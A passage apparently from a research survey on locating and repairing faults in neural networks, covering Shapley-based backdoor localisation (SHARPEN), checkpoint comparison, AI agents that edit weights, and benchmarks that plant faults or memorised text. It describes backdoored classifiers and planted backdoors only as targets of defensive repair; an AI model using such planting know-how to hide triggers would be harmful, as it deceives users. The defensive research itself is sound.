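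CARE's census network has 139 neurons, which form about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ different sets of 13. That is too many to test, but researchers can still test a few chosen sets. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proposes checking whether two heads interact by running the two interventions that patching only one head omits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores whole sets of heads in both directions, so interactions affect the scores. Its comparison with single-head ranking also changes the ranking objective, so it can't show how much joint scoring helped.

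Methods that link suspicious neurons into chains can make a related mistake. A neuron can affect a second neuron, and the second can affect the answer, while the first makes no difference to the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked. The boulder did not cause his survival, since he would have lived without it. An intervention therefore has to measure a neuron's effect on the final output, not just on the next neuron in the chain.

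### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, can assign credit to neurons that act together. If we switch the neurons one by one from their normal values to their faulty ones, each switch adds some amount to the error. A neuron's Shapley value is the average amount its switch adds over every possible order.

When either P or Q is enough, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. When both are needed, whichever comes last adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each neuron averages 0.5 in both cases, so neither disappears from the ranking, and the values always add up to the total effect. But because the scores are the same in both cases, they can't show whether a repair has to change both neurons or only one.

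Computing exact Shapley values takes far too long in a large network. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a repair method that approximates these values with Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares a network's activations with reference activations from other inputs and passes contributions back from the output in one sweep. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the curve with a straight line between the reference point and the actual one.

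This gives the correct contribution for neuron E, which the gradient missed. As E rises from its reference value of 1 to its actual value of 5, F falls from 2 to 0, an average slope of −0.5. F counts twice towards the score, so E's contribution is −0.5 × 2 × 4 = −4.

However, the straight line can divide the credit wrongly. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 2P + Q − 2 when this is positive, and P and Q both rise from 0 to 1. Neither can switch the neuron on alone, but together they make it output 1, so their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The sum inside the ReLU rises by 3, of which P supplies 2 and Q supplies 1, so Deep SHAP credits P with 0.67 and Q with 0.33. The total is right, but P gets more credit because its weight is larger, even though both inputs were equally necessary.

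### How SHARPEN locates a backdoor

Sun, Chen and colleagues explain the localisation with a backdoored image classifier.

1. They run Deep SHAP on images with the trigger, using clean images as the reference. They do this for the backdoored network and for a copy from before the attack.
2. For every unit in a layer, they take the absolute difference between its contributions in the two networks. The layer's score is the average of these differences.
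3. They keep the highest-scoring layers and rank the neurons in them by the same difference.
4. They take the top K neurons in each of these layers. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, a suspicious activation leads them to the filter that produced it and to the weights in that filter with the largest products of weight and input.

In one test on a backdoored network, selecting K = 20 neurons worked best. Smaller selections missed neurons that the repair needed, and larger ones made the search harder. The search uses CMA-ES, which draws candidate changes from a normal distribution and repeatedly adjusts the distribution towards the better ones. The search adapts to which weights need to change together, so the repair stage also takes some account of how they act together. The search objective combines the remaining misbehaviour, the loss of accuracy, the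 distance from normal activations and the size of the change.

Step 1 seriously limits the method's use against backdoors, because a defender who has the network from before the attack could use it instead of repairing the new one. In the experiments, the researchers had the earlier network because they trained it normally and then added the backdoor. According to its general description, the method requires only benign inputs and inputs that trigger the fault, but the published scoring formulas compare two networks.

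### SHARPEN's results

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three image networks with three kinds of backdoor each. On VGG13, it cut the attacks' success rate by 98.7% on average and reduced accuracy by about 1%. On ResNet18, it cut the success rate by almost 100% and accuracy rose. SHARPEN worked less well on VGG16, where two of the three attacks kept more than a tenth of their original success rate and removing the third reduced accuracy by 11.3%.

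CARE came fairly close to SHARPEN on the two smaller problems but failed on VGG16, where it reduced the attacks by less than 2%. On images altered to cause errors, CARE had the second-best overall score, 91.1, behind SHARPEN's 96.9. In five fairness repairs, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% on average and accuracy by 1.8%.

SHARPEN and CARE use different search algorithms, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of Shapley values. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the localisation separately by running the same search on the highest-ranked, random or lowest-ranked neurons.

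| Defect | Reduction with top-ranked neurons | With random neurons | With bottom-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Altered images, VGG13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial unfairness, census network | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

The ranking finds neurons that can be used to remove the defect. A second search algorithm also worked with the selected neurons in the fairness repairs, so the result does not depend on CMA-ES. But random choice is a weak baseline in a large network, where most neurons may have little influence on the defect. The experiment didn't test neurons chosen by activation, by gradient or by CARE's single interventions, so it doesn't show whether sharing credit among neurons improved the selection.

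### Bounding the effect of many values at once

In *VeRe*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) take another approach to the choice of value. They object that gradient and causal methods depend heavily on the quality of the available negatives and on rules of thumb for choosing layers or neurons, so they calculate each neuron's "repair significance" with linear relaxation. This technique comes from formal verification, which tries to prove how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs.

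Linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear step between two straight lines and carries the bounds forward to the output. In the toy network, letting B vary between 1 and 2 on the negatives lets s range from −1 to 1, so changing B could correct the error. Letting A vary between 0 and 4 leaves s at −1. One calculation covers every value in the range, whereas an intervention tests a single value.

The bounds are exact here because the toy network's score is a straight-line function of its neurons. They are looser when there are ReLU neurons between those neurons and the score. If a ReLU neuron's sum can lie between −1 and 3, the line that bounds its output from above gives 0.75 at a sum of 0, where the neuron outputs 0. Such errors can build up over many layers and make a neuron's possible effect look larger than it is.

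Ma, Yang and colleagues report that VeRe cut the success rate of backdoors from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, with a 0.9% drop in performance, and repaired all 36 safety tasks. In a later paper with the same first author, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) credit VeRe with localising more precisely when data are scarce. They add that it still needs clean data for the repair and does not guarantee that the repaired network obeys the rule, because it uses the bounds to choose what to change, not to prove that the change worked.

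## Can faulty weights be found from training history or from the weights themselves?

Activations, gradients and interventions come from running the finished network. Earlier versions saved during training can show what changed when an answer went wrong. The stored weights may also contain irregularities, and in November 2026 several groups published tests of AI agents that look for them.

### Comparing two checkpoints

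A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, often after each epoch (one pass through the training data). In *NEURECOVER*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) present NeuRecover, a five-step method that compares the final checkpoint with an earlier one. They assume that an error is easier to correct if the network handled the same input correctly earlier in training.

1. It runs both checkpoints on labelled inputs that the network did not train on. An input has regressed if the earlier checkpoint classified it correctly and the final one does not. It has improved if the opposite is true.
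2. For every weight in the fully connected layers, it calculates the change between the two checkpoints. It also calculates the gradient of the loss and the forward impact (the weight times the activation it multiplies), once on the regressed inputs and once on the improved ones.
3. For each of these five numbers, it lists the N weights with the highest values.
4. It keeps the weights in the set (G_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ D) \ (G_imp ∩ F_imp). G and F are the lists for gradient and forward impact, and D is the list for weight change. A weight must be on all three lists in the first bracket, and it drops out if it is on both lists in the second.
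5. It searches for new values for these weights with particle swarm optimisation.

NeuRecover selects weights using only the regressed inputs, which are some of the negatives, and the improved inputs, which are some of the positives. Inputs that were wrong at both checkpoints, or right at both, do not affect the selection.

In the toy network of three neurons, suppose B's outgoing weight was −1 at the earlier checkpoint and is now −2, while A's and C's weights stayed at 0 and 3. The two negatives scored 1 then and score −1 now, so they have regressed. The table gives absolute values, with N set to 2. Its last two rows are for the extra sample used before, which has activations of 0, 2 and 1 and a correct score below 0.

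| Number | A | B | C | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weight | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, and A or C |
| Gradient, regressed inputs | 2.92 | 1.46 | 0.73 | A, B |
| Forward impact, regressed inputs | 0 | 4 | 3 | B, C |
| Gradient, improved input | 0 | 0.54 | 0.27 | B, C |
| Forward impact, improved input | 0 | 4 | 3 | B, C |

Without the extra sample, only B's weight is on all of the first three lists, so NeuRecover selects the weight that caused the error. The extra sample scored 1 at the earlier checkpoint and scores −1 now, so it has improved. If we include it, B is also on the last two lists, and the method selects nothing. Leaving B alone is sensible, because raising its weight enough to correct the negatives would spoil the extra sample. But raising A's weight would work, and NeuRecover can't select it because A's forward impact is 0.

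### How much the history helps

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on nine image classifiers, which combined three network designs with three datasets (CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs). In the networks trained for ten epochs, it corrected 6% to 18% of the errors but made 0.7% to 9.2% of the correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose in only two of the nine, whereas retraining from the start with the extra data raised it in all nine.

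NeuRecover was more useful for targeting one type of error, such as cats mistaken for dogs. It corrected 2% to 12% of the targeted errors and made at most about 2% of correct answers wrong, compared with 2.3% to 12.7% for retraining. Tokui and colleagues therefore recommend it where each new error requires a costly safety review.

Tokui and colleagues also compared NeuRecover with the 2019 version of Arachne, which they had to reimplement. Averaged over the nine ten-epoch networks, the break rate was 3.8% for NeuRecover and 12.4% for Arachne. Most of this advantage seems to come from the search and not from the training history. NeuRecover's search objective uses the shares of negatives corrected and positives preserved, while Arachne's uses raw counts. When they kept the history-based selection but switched to Arachne's objective, the average break rate rose to 15.6%, which is worse than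 Arachne's.

The parts of the selection that use training history had smaller effects. Without the step that excludes weights important to the improved inputs, the average break rate was 5.4%. Without the requirement that a weight had changed a lot, it was 4.0%, and average accuracy was almost the same as with the full method.

The choice of checkpoints may explain why the weight changes helped so little. Tokui and colleagues compared only adjacent epochs, such as the ninth and tenth. In one CIFAR-10 network, 488 test images regressed between these epochs and 477 improved, so much of the change may have been ordinary fluctuation. Across the nine networks, regressions made up only 7% to 41% of the errors, and each network had already been wrong on the rest one epoch earlier. Comparing against an older checkpoint might reveal more regressions, but more of the weights would also have changed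 for unrelated reasons.

Some errors have no useful training history because the network never classified those inputs correctly. Also, anyone repairing a downloaded model usually has only its final weights.

### Agents that read the weights

In weight-space programming, a language model that can run programs reads a network's weights and writes code to edit them, without using gradients. This agent can usually also run the network a limited number of times, so its evidence often includes some activations.

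Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave this task to Claude Opus 5.5. They planted faults that can occur when someone moves a vision model to a new system, such as colour channels in the wrong order. The agent had the weights, a few hundred images and up to 50 runs of the model. After the first round of experiments, they did not tell the agent whether the model had a fault.

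One experiment used five new kinds of fault that the repair scripts did not cover. Each kind was planted three times in a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. The agent used a different clue for each kind.

| Planted fault | Clue |
|---|---|
| Reversed sign of one layer's weights | The average input to the next normalisation layer was the negative of the stored average, but the variance matched |
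| Filters shifted by one position in six layers | The pattern of large and small weights was one position out of place |
| Input channels of one layer in reverse order | The channels no longer corresponded to those of the layer before |
| Three pairs of classes exchanged in the output layer | The classes did not match those in a second output layer that the model also contained |
| Scale and offset exchanged in a normalisation layer | Most of the scales were negative |

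The agent diagnosed and repaired all 15 models, using a median of four runs of the network. Each repair recovered at least 97% of the lost score. A script that Li and colleagues had written for the earlier kinds of fault repaired 4 of the 15. Fine-tuning the whole network on 200 labelled images typically recovered 91% of the lost score for two of the faults and 49% to 69% for the other three.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the script is one-sided, because they chose faults they knew the script did not cover. Adding five tests to the script would have been enough to repair those faults. On 48 models with the earlier kinds of fault, the script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. The agent's advantage is therefore that nobody had to list the possible faults in advance. The agent also left all 21 fault-free models unchanged.

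### A record of what is normal

Some of these clues are themselves a small piece of training history. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs, and in many vision models it stores the mean and variance that each channel had during training. Li and colleagues measure how far a layer has departed from this record as

d = median over channels of |log(measured variance ÷ stored variance)|

The first layer where d is unusually high shows roughly where the fault is. Vision transformers store no such record, and of 12 faulty ones, the agent repaired 4 and wrongly declared another 4 fault-free. When Li and colleagues supplied activation statistics from the healthy model, the agent repaired 8 and declared none fault-free.

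Other faults can be found by checking the weights against a property that training preserves. Li and colleagues added a constant of 6 to an object detector's bias for "background", so that it found fewer objects. During training, the gradient for each class's bias is the probability the network gives that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to 0, and ordinary gradient descent leaves the sum of the biases where it started, near 0. Two of the three agents identified the fault without needing labelled images. They found that the biases added up to 6.03, saw that the excess was all in the background bias, and subtracted it.

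### Damage from training on wrong labels

Agents did much worse when the damage came from training. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks that involve building, analysing or changing small networks. In one task, the agent had to repair a 327,628-parameter classifier of 12 cat and dog breeds. The researchers had trained its last two layers further on wrongly labelled photographs. In each of two groups of four similar breeds, they had labelled photographs of three breeds as the fourth.

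The researchers gave the agent the damaged network's weights, told it which breeds had been given which wrong names, and explained in full how the faulty training had worked. The agent had neither photographs nor the original layers, but it could run the network up to 50 times on images it made itself. To pass, the repaired network's accuracy had to be no more than 8 percentage points below the healthy network's, allowing for sampling error, both on all 12 breeds and on the four whose names had not changed.

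The researchers saved ten networks at five stages of the faulty training. One round uses each wrongly labelled photograph once.

| Rounds of faulty training | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired by the agent, of 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Networks repaired by three fixed programs together, of 10 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The agent already knew which layers had changed. The hard part was working out how each weight had changed and by how much. The agent mainly removed a uniform shift from each row of weights. This shift accounts for most of the damage early on, but a smaller share as the damage spreads into the hidden units. The agent guessed the size of the correction from weight statistics and usually made it too small. It never ran a repaired network before submitting it. After eight rounds of faulty training and the agent's repair, accuracy on the six breeds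 that had lost their names still averaged 29.9 points below the healthy network's.

The agent wrote the fixed programs in the table for networks it repaired. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani ran three of them unchanged on all the networks. These programs also strengthen the output weights of the breeds that lost their names. The results show that the damaged weights often contain enough information for a repair, even after four rounds. But the combined figure apparently counts a network if any of the three programs repaired it, and without photographs it would be hard to tell which one had worked.

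Newer models may do better. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave eight models a small set of the hardest tasks, and only GPT-6.2 Astra solved the task of repairing a mislabelled classifier.

### Why a reversible fault is easier to find

A structured fault applies one simple rule to many weights. If W is the original set of weights and T is the rule, the damaged weights are T(W). For a flipped filter or a reversed sign, applying the rule again restores the original, so T(T(W)) = W. Once the agent has identified the rule and the layer, it can calculate the exact repair. Only a few plausible rules need testing, and every weight in the layer provides evidence about which one was applied.

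Faulty training makes many small changes, each of which depends on the photographs and on the weights at that moment. The result is W + Δ, where W is the original weights and Δ is the total change, which can be different for every weight. We can't recover W and Δ from their sum unless we know something more about one of them. Ordinary errors are even harder to trace, because the network may never have had a W that gave the right answer.

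Between these extremes, success depends on how much information the fault leaves. Li and colleagues shuffled the input channels of one layer in three copies of the pixel-labelling network. The agent found the layer every time but recovered the order only once. A layer with 256 channels has about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders, so knowing that the channels were shuffled isn't enough to restore them. When they erased part of the stored means and variances in the object detector, the agent diagnosed the fault in all three cases but recovered only 59% to 72% of the lost score, since the original values were gone.

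Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's tasks show the same contrast. GPT-6 Astra passed all 59 repair attempts in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 25 of 79 on classifiers trained with wrong labels. In one of the easier tasks, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani overwrote 4 to 9 neurons in a network whose output stays the same when its inputs are reordered in certain ways, so its healthy neurons come in matching groups. GPT-6 Astra found the neurons that fitted no group and rewrote them as the missing members.

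In those 59 attempts, the researchers used networks they had written with a program, which may be easier to read than trained ones. But Li and colleagues planted their faults in ordinary trained networks, so the structure of the fault probably matters too.

A fault can be hard to repair even when it has an exact inverse. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, planted two or three reversible faults in each of 42 networks and designed them so that the altered weights looked normal. GPT-6.2 Astra solved about 73% of these problems within the 25-minute limit. Claude Opus 5.5, which had repaired all 15 networks for Li and colleagues, solved about 5%.

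Faro and colleagues found that agents in these tests usually located the faults but often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet risen. Fixing one fault alone recovered less than 20% of the loss, so an agent had to keep the first correct edit while it looked for the next. The researchers used a loose standard, counting a fault as found if the agent edited or named one of the altered blocks of weights.

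### Clues that a real failure might not leave

Planting a fault can leave traces unrelated to the network's behaviour. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) had GPT-6 Astra repair two models that answer questions about images. The healthy weights had 16-bit precision but were stored in 32-bit files, so the last 16 bits of each were 0. Multiplying some weights by a constant, or adding noise to them, put nonzero values in those bits, which in effect marked the damaged weights.

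The agent noticed this, and its repairs raised the smaller model's accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, slightly above the healthy model's 83.3%. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, which left the damage in place and changed none of the test answers. After this rounding, five of six attempts ended without an edit, and the sixth changed healthy weights. On the larger model, the agent often still found the rescaled rows by their size but never found the noise, and accuracy rose by about 4 points instead of 17.

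This objection does not apply to the five unfamiliar faults that Li and colleagues planted, because reversing signs and moving weights around leave the digits of each weight unchanged. Aluguvelly's agent did not find swapped rows or columns without a hint, whereas Li and colleagues' agent found reversed channels and exchanged classes. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' network had stored statistics and a second output layer to compare against.

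A successful repair also doesn't show that the agent found the weights that caused the error. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 repaired a faulty car-control network by changing 387 parameters, while GPT-6 Astra repaired the same network by changing about 6,000.

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes a fault that nobody had planted, in which a single particle with very little energy could change a trained classifier's answer. Most of the agents' repairs used a few neurons to detect such particles, then made the rest of the network ignore them. Like the change to A in the toy network, these repairs correct the error by adding something useful, without identifying any faulty weight.

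## How can we tell whether the right weights were found?

To measure localisation precision, we need to know which weights are at fault, but nobody knows this for an error that arose in ordinary training. Sohn and colleagues raised this problem in 2019, pointing out that because nobody writes a trained network's errors, there is no record of their causes like the one we can collect for bugs in programs.

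Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) object in *LACUNA* that treating a trusted localisation method's output as the correct answer is circular, because another method's score would then show only how closely it agrees with the trusted one. A successful repair is also weak evidence, since changing a weight that didn't cause an error can still correct it. Researchers therefore either plant a fault in a known place, or change the selected neurons and measure how the network's behaviour responds.

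### Planting a fault in one weight

Sohn and colleagues tested the 2022 version of Arachne by damaging one weight and checking how highly Arachne ranked it.

1. They chose a weight at random from all layers, but only among weights with an above-average gradient to the network's output.
2. They added random noise to it, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, until the network's answer changed on at least 0.1% of the test inputs. A change from wrong to right also counted.
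3. They ranked all the weights in three ways: with Arachne's full method, by gradient alone and in random order.

They did this 30 times on each of three image classifiers and scored the rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of faulty weights found against the share of healthy weights passed as we go down a ranking. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty weight ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. When only one weight is faulty, the AUC is the share of the other weights that rank below it, so if 5 of 100 healthy weights rank above it, the AUC is 0.95.

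| Network | Answers changed by the fault (average) | AUC, full method | AUC, gradient alone | AUC, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
| German traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

The full method did at least as well as gradients alone on every network, and clearly better on Fashion-MNIST. Sohn and colleagues suspect that gradients work best when the damaged weight has a large effect, which would explain why gradients did worst on the network where the faults changed the fewest answers.

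Even with an AUC of 0.9945, about 440 of the Fashion-MNIST network's roughly 79,400 weights ranked above the damaged one on average. With gradients alone, about 6,100 did. Arachne passes only about eight weights to the repair stage on this network, so a damaged weight ranked 441st would not reach it. But the average of 440 could come from a few very bad runs, with the damaged weight near the top in all the others. Repair depends on how often the damaged weight was among those Arachne would have selected, which Sohn and colleagues do not report.

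### How the test favours the method

The choice of weights to damage makes the test easier. Both of Arachne's scores depend on how strongly the output responds to a change in a weight, and only weights with an above-average response could be damaged. If 20% of the weights meet that condition, a method that ranked those weights first, in random order, would have an AUC of 0.9 without using any information about the fault. The damage also had to change at least 0.1% of answers, which further favours influential weights.

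The noise may also make the damaged weight easy to find. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, trained weights are usually much smaller than 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 probably makes the damaged weight one of the largest in its layer. Arachne's forward impact rises with a weight's size, which could account for much of the full method's advantage over gradients on Fashion-MNIST. Two further baselines would help check this, one that sorts the weights by size alone and one that ranks them before the damage. If the chosen weight already ranked near the top before the damage, its high rank afterwards would reflect its general influence rather than the fault.

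Most real errors also don't come from a single damaged weight. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that many weights usually contribute to a misclassification, so each has a smaller effect than in their experiment. They take the good result on Fashion-MNIST, where the effects were smallest, as a sign that the method can handle such errors. But each of those faults still came from one badly damaged weight, and the method may not find the weights responsible when many are each slightly wrong.

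*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) makes a similar criticism of planted faults in general. Adding noise to trained weights or deleting a layer does not imitate the mistakes developers make, and earlier research found such changes less sensitive for assessing the quality of a test set. The study instead uses a tool that plants faults in the training code or data, based on a systematic analysis of real ones. These faults are more realistic, but their known location is in the training program, and nobody knows which weights they damaged.

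Researchers also need to check that a planted fault has any effect. The 0.1% threshold does this for Arachne. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for faults planted before fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tune a clean model and a faulty one from the same random seeds, and keep the fault only if a statistical test finds a consistent difference between the two. They also run the test on pairs of clean models with different seeds to measure how often ordinary training noise is mistaken for a fault.

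### One damaged network, two possible faults

Even a realistic planted fault does not always have a single correct location. For example, damaging one weight in either of two healthy networks could have produced the toy network of three neurons.

| Network | A's weight | B's weight | C's weight | s on positives | s on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy network 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
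| Healthy network 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Damaged network | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

We can plant a fault by setting A's weight to 0 in network 1 or by changing B's weight from −1 to −2 in network 2. Both changes produce the same damaged network, so a method that uses only this network and its samples must give the same ranking in both cases. Whichever of the two weights it ranks first, it will be right in one case and wrong in the other, even though undoing either change corrects the errors.

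A test that accepts only the location of a planted fault can mark a useful answer as wrong, because other changes may fix the error equally well. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) examined faulty training programs for which a correct fix was already known. Starting from one of these programs, the researchers made small changes step by step and found 13 alternative fixes that performed at least as well as the known one. They therefore scored the localisation tools twice, once against the known fix alone and once with the alternatives included.

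### Writing a sentence into known neurons

Interpretability researchers have the same problem with language models, where they are often looking for the source of a memorised text instead of an error. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) presents two tests, one with a known answer and one without.

In the test with a known answer, researchers write new information into neurons they have chosen. Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model and randomly chose 1% or 0.1% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. They then trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence.

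A localisation method then had to name a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer. Its score was the recall, the share of the chosen neurons that it named. Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- **Activations** multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights.
- **Integrated gradients** adds up the gradients as a layer's activations rise from 0 to their actual values.
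- **Zero-out** sets one neuron at a time to 0 and measures how much worse the model predicts the text.
- **Slimming** multiplies every neuron's activation by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. It then trains these numbers to keep the text while pushing as many of them as possible towards 0.
- **Hard Concrete** does the same but pushes each number close to either 0 or 1, so that neurons are nearly always fully on or fully off.

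On Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons. When Hard Concrete could name 0.1% of the model's neurons, it found 48.5% of the ones storing the sentence. About half of the neurons it named were correct, since it named roughly as many as had been chosen to store the sentence. When it could name 0.5%, it found 86.7% of the neurons storing the sentence, but only about one in six of the neurons it named was correct.

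Recall at a small cutoff is a harder test than AUC. If a damaged weight in Arachne's experiment ranked 441st of 79,400, it would fall outside the top 0.5% (397 weights), and the recall for that run would be 0.

This test can mislead because training may leave some of the chosen neurons with no part in recalling the sentence, and a method that rightly left them out would score lower. Chang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing fewer neurons, which makes the model less likely to memorise the sentence without using all of them. Methods found a larger share of the chosen neurons when 0.1% of neurons were chosen than when 1% were. Chang and colleagues suggest that the information was more concentrated and therefore easier to find. The weights may also have had to change more, which would make them stand out.

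### Deleting memorised text

The other test uses text that the models memorised during their original training, so no one knows where it is stored. Chang and colleagues collected 505 such passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. These included poems, software licences, lists and addresses. For each passage, they zeroed the highest-ranked neurons in every layer except the bottom one and measured how many of the tokens (words or parts of words) after the opening the model still predicted correctly.

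They deleted neurons instead of retraining weights because retraining can change a model's answer even if the location is wrong. Deletion is less likely to hide a poor choice of location. But any serious damage will make a model forget a passage, so they also measured the effect on the other memorised passages.

The table gives the results of both tests for Pythia-2.8B, with 0.5% of neurons named or deleted. The injected sentences were in 0.1% of the neurons.

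| Method | Recall of injected neurons | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Activations | 52.5% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Zero-out | 26.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

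The two tests agree on the top two methods and on random choice, but the order of the methods in between depends on the test and the model. Chang and colleagues conclude that the tests rank the methods consistently, with activations last. On this model, however, activations found far more of the injected neurons than integrated gradients did, though deleting the neurons they picked erased less of the target passage. On the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, integrated gradients found 53.5% of the injected neurons with a cutoff of 0.1%, and activations found only 11.1%.

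The agreement also covers only part of what the deletion test measures. Hard Concrete erased the most of the target passage but did the most damage to other passages. With integrated gradients, the fall on the target was 14 times the fall on other passages, compared with 5 times for Hard Concrete. Someone who wants to remove one error without spoiling correct answers might therefore prefer integrated gradients, even though it erases less of the target. The injection test has no equivalent of this comparison, because nobody knows which neurons hold the other passages.

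Deleting the neurons for one address often made the model forget other addresses too, and the same happened among quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods are imprecise, or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The deletion test can't distinguish these explanations, and if the second is right, no method could find neurons that belong to one passage alone.

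Zero-out ranks neurons by the effect of deleting them, as the test does, but it deletes them one at a time. It still did much worse than the two methods that adjust all the neurons together, which fits the earlier evidence that changing single neurons doesn't predict the effect of changing several at once. Chang and colleagues also found that deleting a few neurons in every layer of GPT2-XL usually erased more of a passage than deleting the same total number in one layer. The exception was the bottom layer, where deletion also damaged the other passages. Memorised text therefore seems to be spread over many layers, unlike the fault in Arachne's test.

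Deletion can also test an answer key that a localisation method produced. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) presents a benchmark of hundreds of "concept vectors", which are groups of weights in two language models that each seem to encode a particular concept. Deleting these vectors removed the associated knowledge, whereas existing methods for making a model forget barely altered them. This partly answers the objection about circularity, because the vectors do affect what the model knows, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is stored nowhere else.

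### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted information in individual weights and on a larger scale. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented people's details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When a training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. They also mixed in ordinary text, which could change any weight, whereas Chang and colleagues had trained on the new sentence alone.

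They also checked whether the planting had made the chosen weights recognisable. A classifier used to identify them had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. Large noise in a single weight would probably be much easier to detect.

They then tested unlearning methods, which make a model forget specific information. Each method had to make the model forget three of the groups and keep three. Boglioni and colleagues measured how much each method changed every weight, then used the AUC to measure how well those changes separated the weights that held the unwanted details from the rest. They scored the changes in several ways and reported each method's best result. On the smaller model's email addresses, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, barely above chance, even though it suppressed the unwanted addresses well. Another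 method, for which they had specified the weights to change, scored 0.915.

The low scores don't mean that localisation in language models is hopeless. The best-scoring method, SimNPO, does not try to locate anything. The other two, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, choose whole layers or modules to edit. The planted weights were scattered at random, so every eligible module contained about the same share of them, and no choice of module could raise the score. Boglioni and colleagues found that these two methods were no more precise within the edited modules, but did not test Hard Concrete or Slimming, which had done best at finding injected neurons. Information stored by ordinary training may also be less evenly spread than a random 5% of the weights, which would make choosing a module more useful than it was here.

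*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* also plants noise and backdoors and compares methods for removing them, including those of Chang and colleagues. Most of the earlier methods sacrificed either speed or effectiveness. The comparison tests removal, so a method could do well without precisely locating the planted material.

### Deletion and restoration

Deleting the selected neurons shows whether a behaviour depends on them while the rest of the network stays the same. For memorised text, that is close to what we want to know. For an error, we also need to know whether a change produces the right answer, not just a different one. If a neuron that supports the right answer is wrongly off when the network makes the error, deleting it changes nothing, but restoring its normal value would correct the error.

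If restoring a neuron's normal activation corrects an error, the neuron's abnormal value is part of the route by which the error reaches the output, but the error may have begun elsewhere. In the toy network, restoring B's activation would correct the negatives even if all of B's own weights were sound and a faulty weight near the input had doubled its activation. Nor does restoration show whether to change B's incoming weights or its outgoing weight. Researchers can answer such questions about individual weights by planting a fault, but only for the kind of fault they planted.

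Causal tracing, which *SIMU* (2025) describes as a way to locate layers, gives no support to any particular weight within a layer.

### Better than chance

The easiest of these tests to pass is comparing the chosen neurons with random ones, and even the weakest method in the deletion test beat random neurons by a wide margin. A harder test would use random neurons with similar activations or gradients, to show whether the method had found neurons tied to the error or just neurons that influence the network's output in general.

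*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes another control, running the same analysis on a network with the same structure but random weights. If a similar finding appears there, the finding cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned. The paper calls even this a low bar. For fault localisation, we could instead keep the trained network and shuffle which samples count as negative or positive. If the method still selects much the same neurons, its selection did not depend on the errors.

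## Does locating the fault lead to better repairs?

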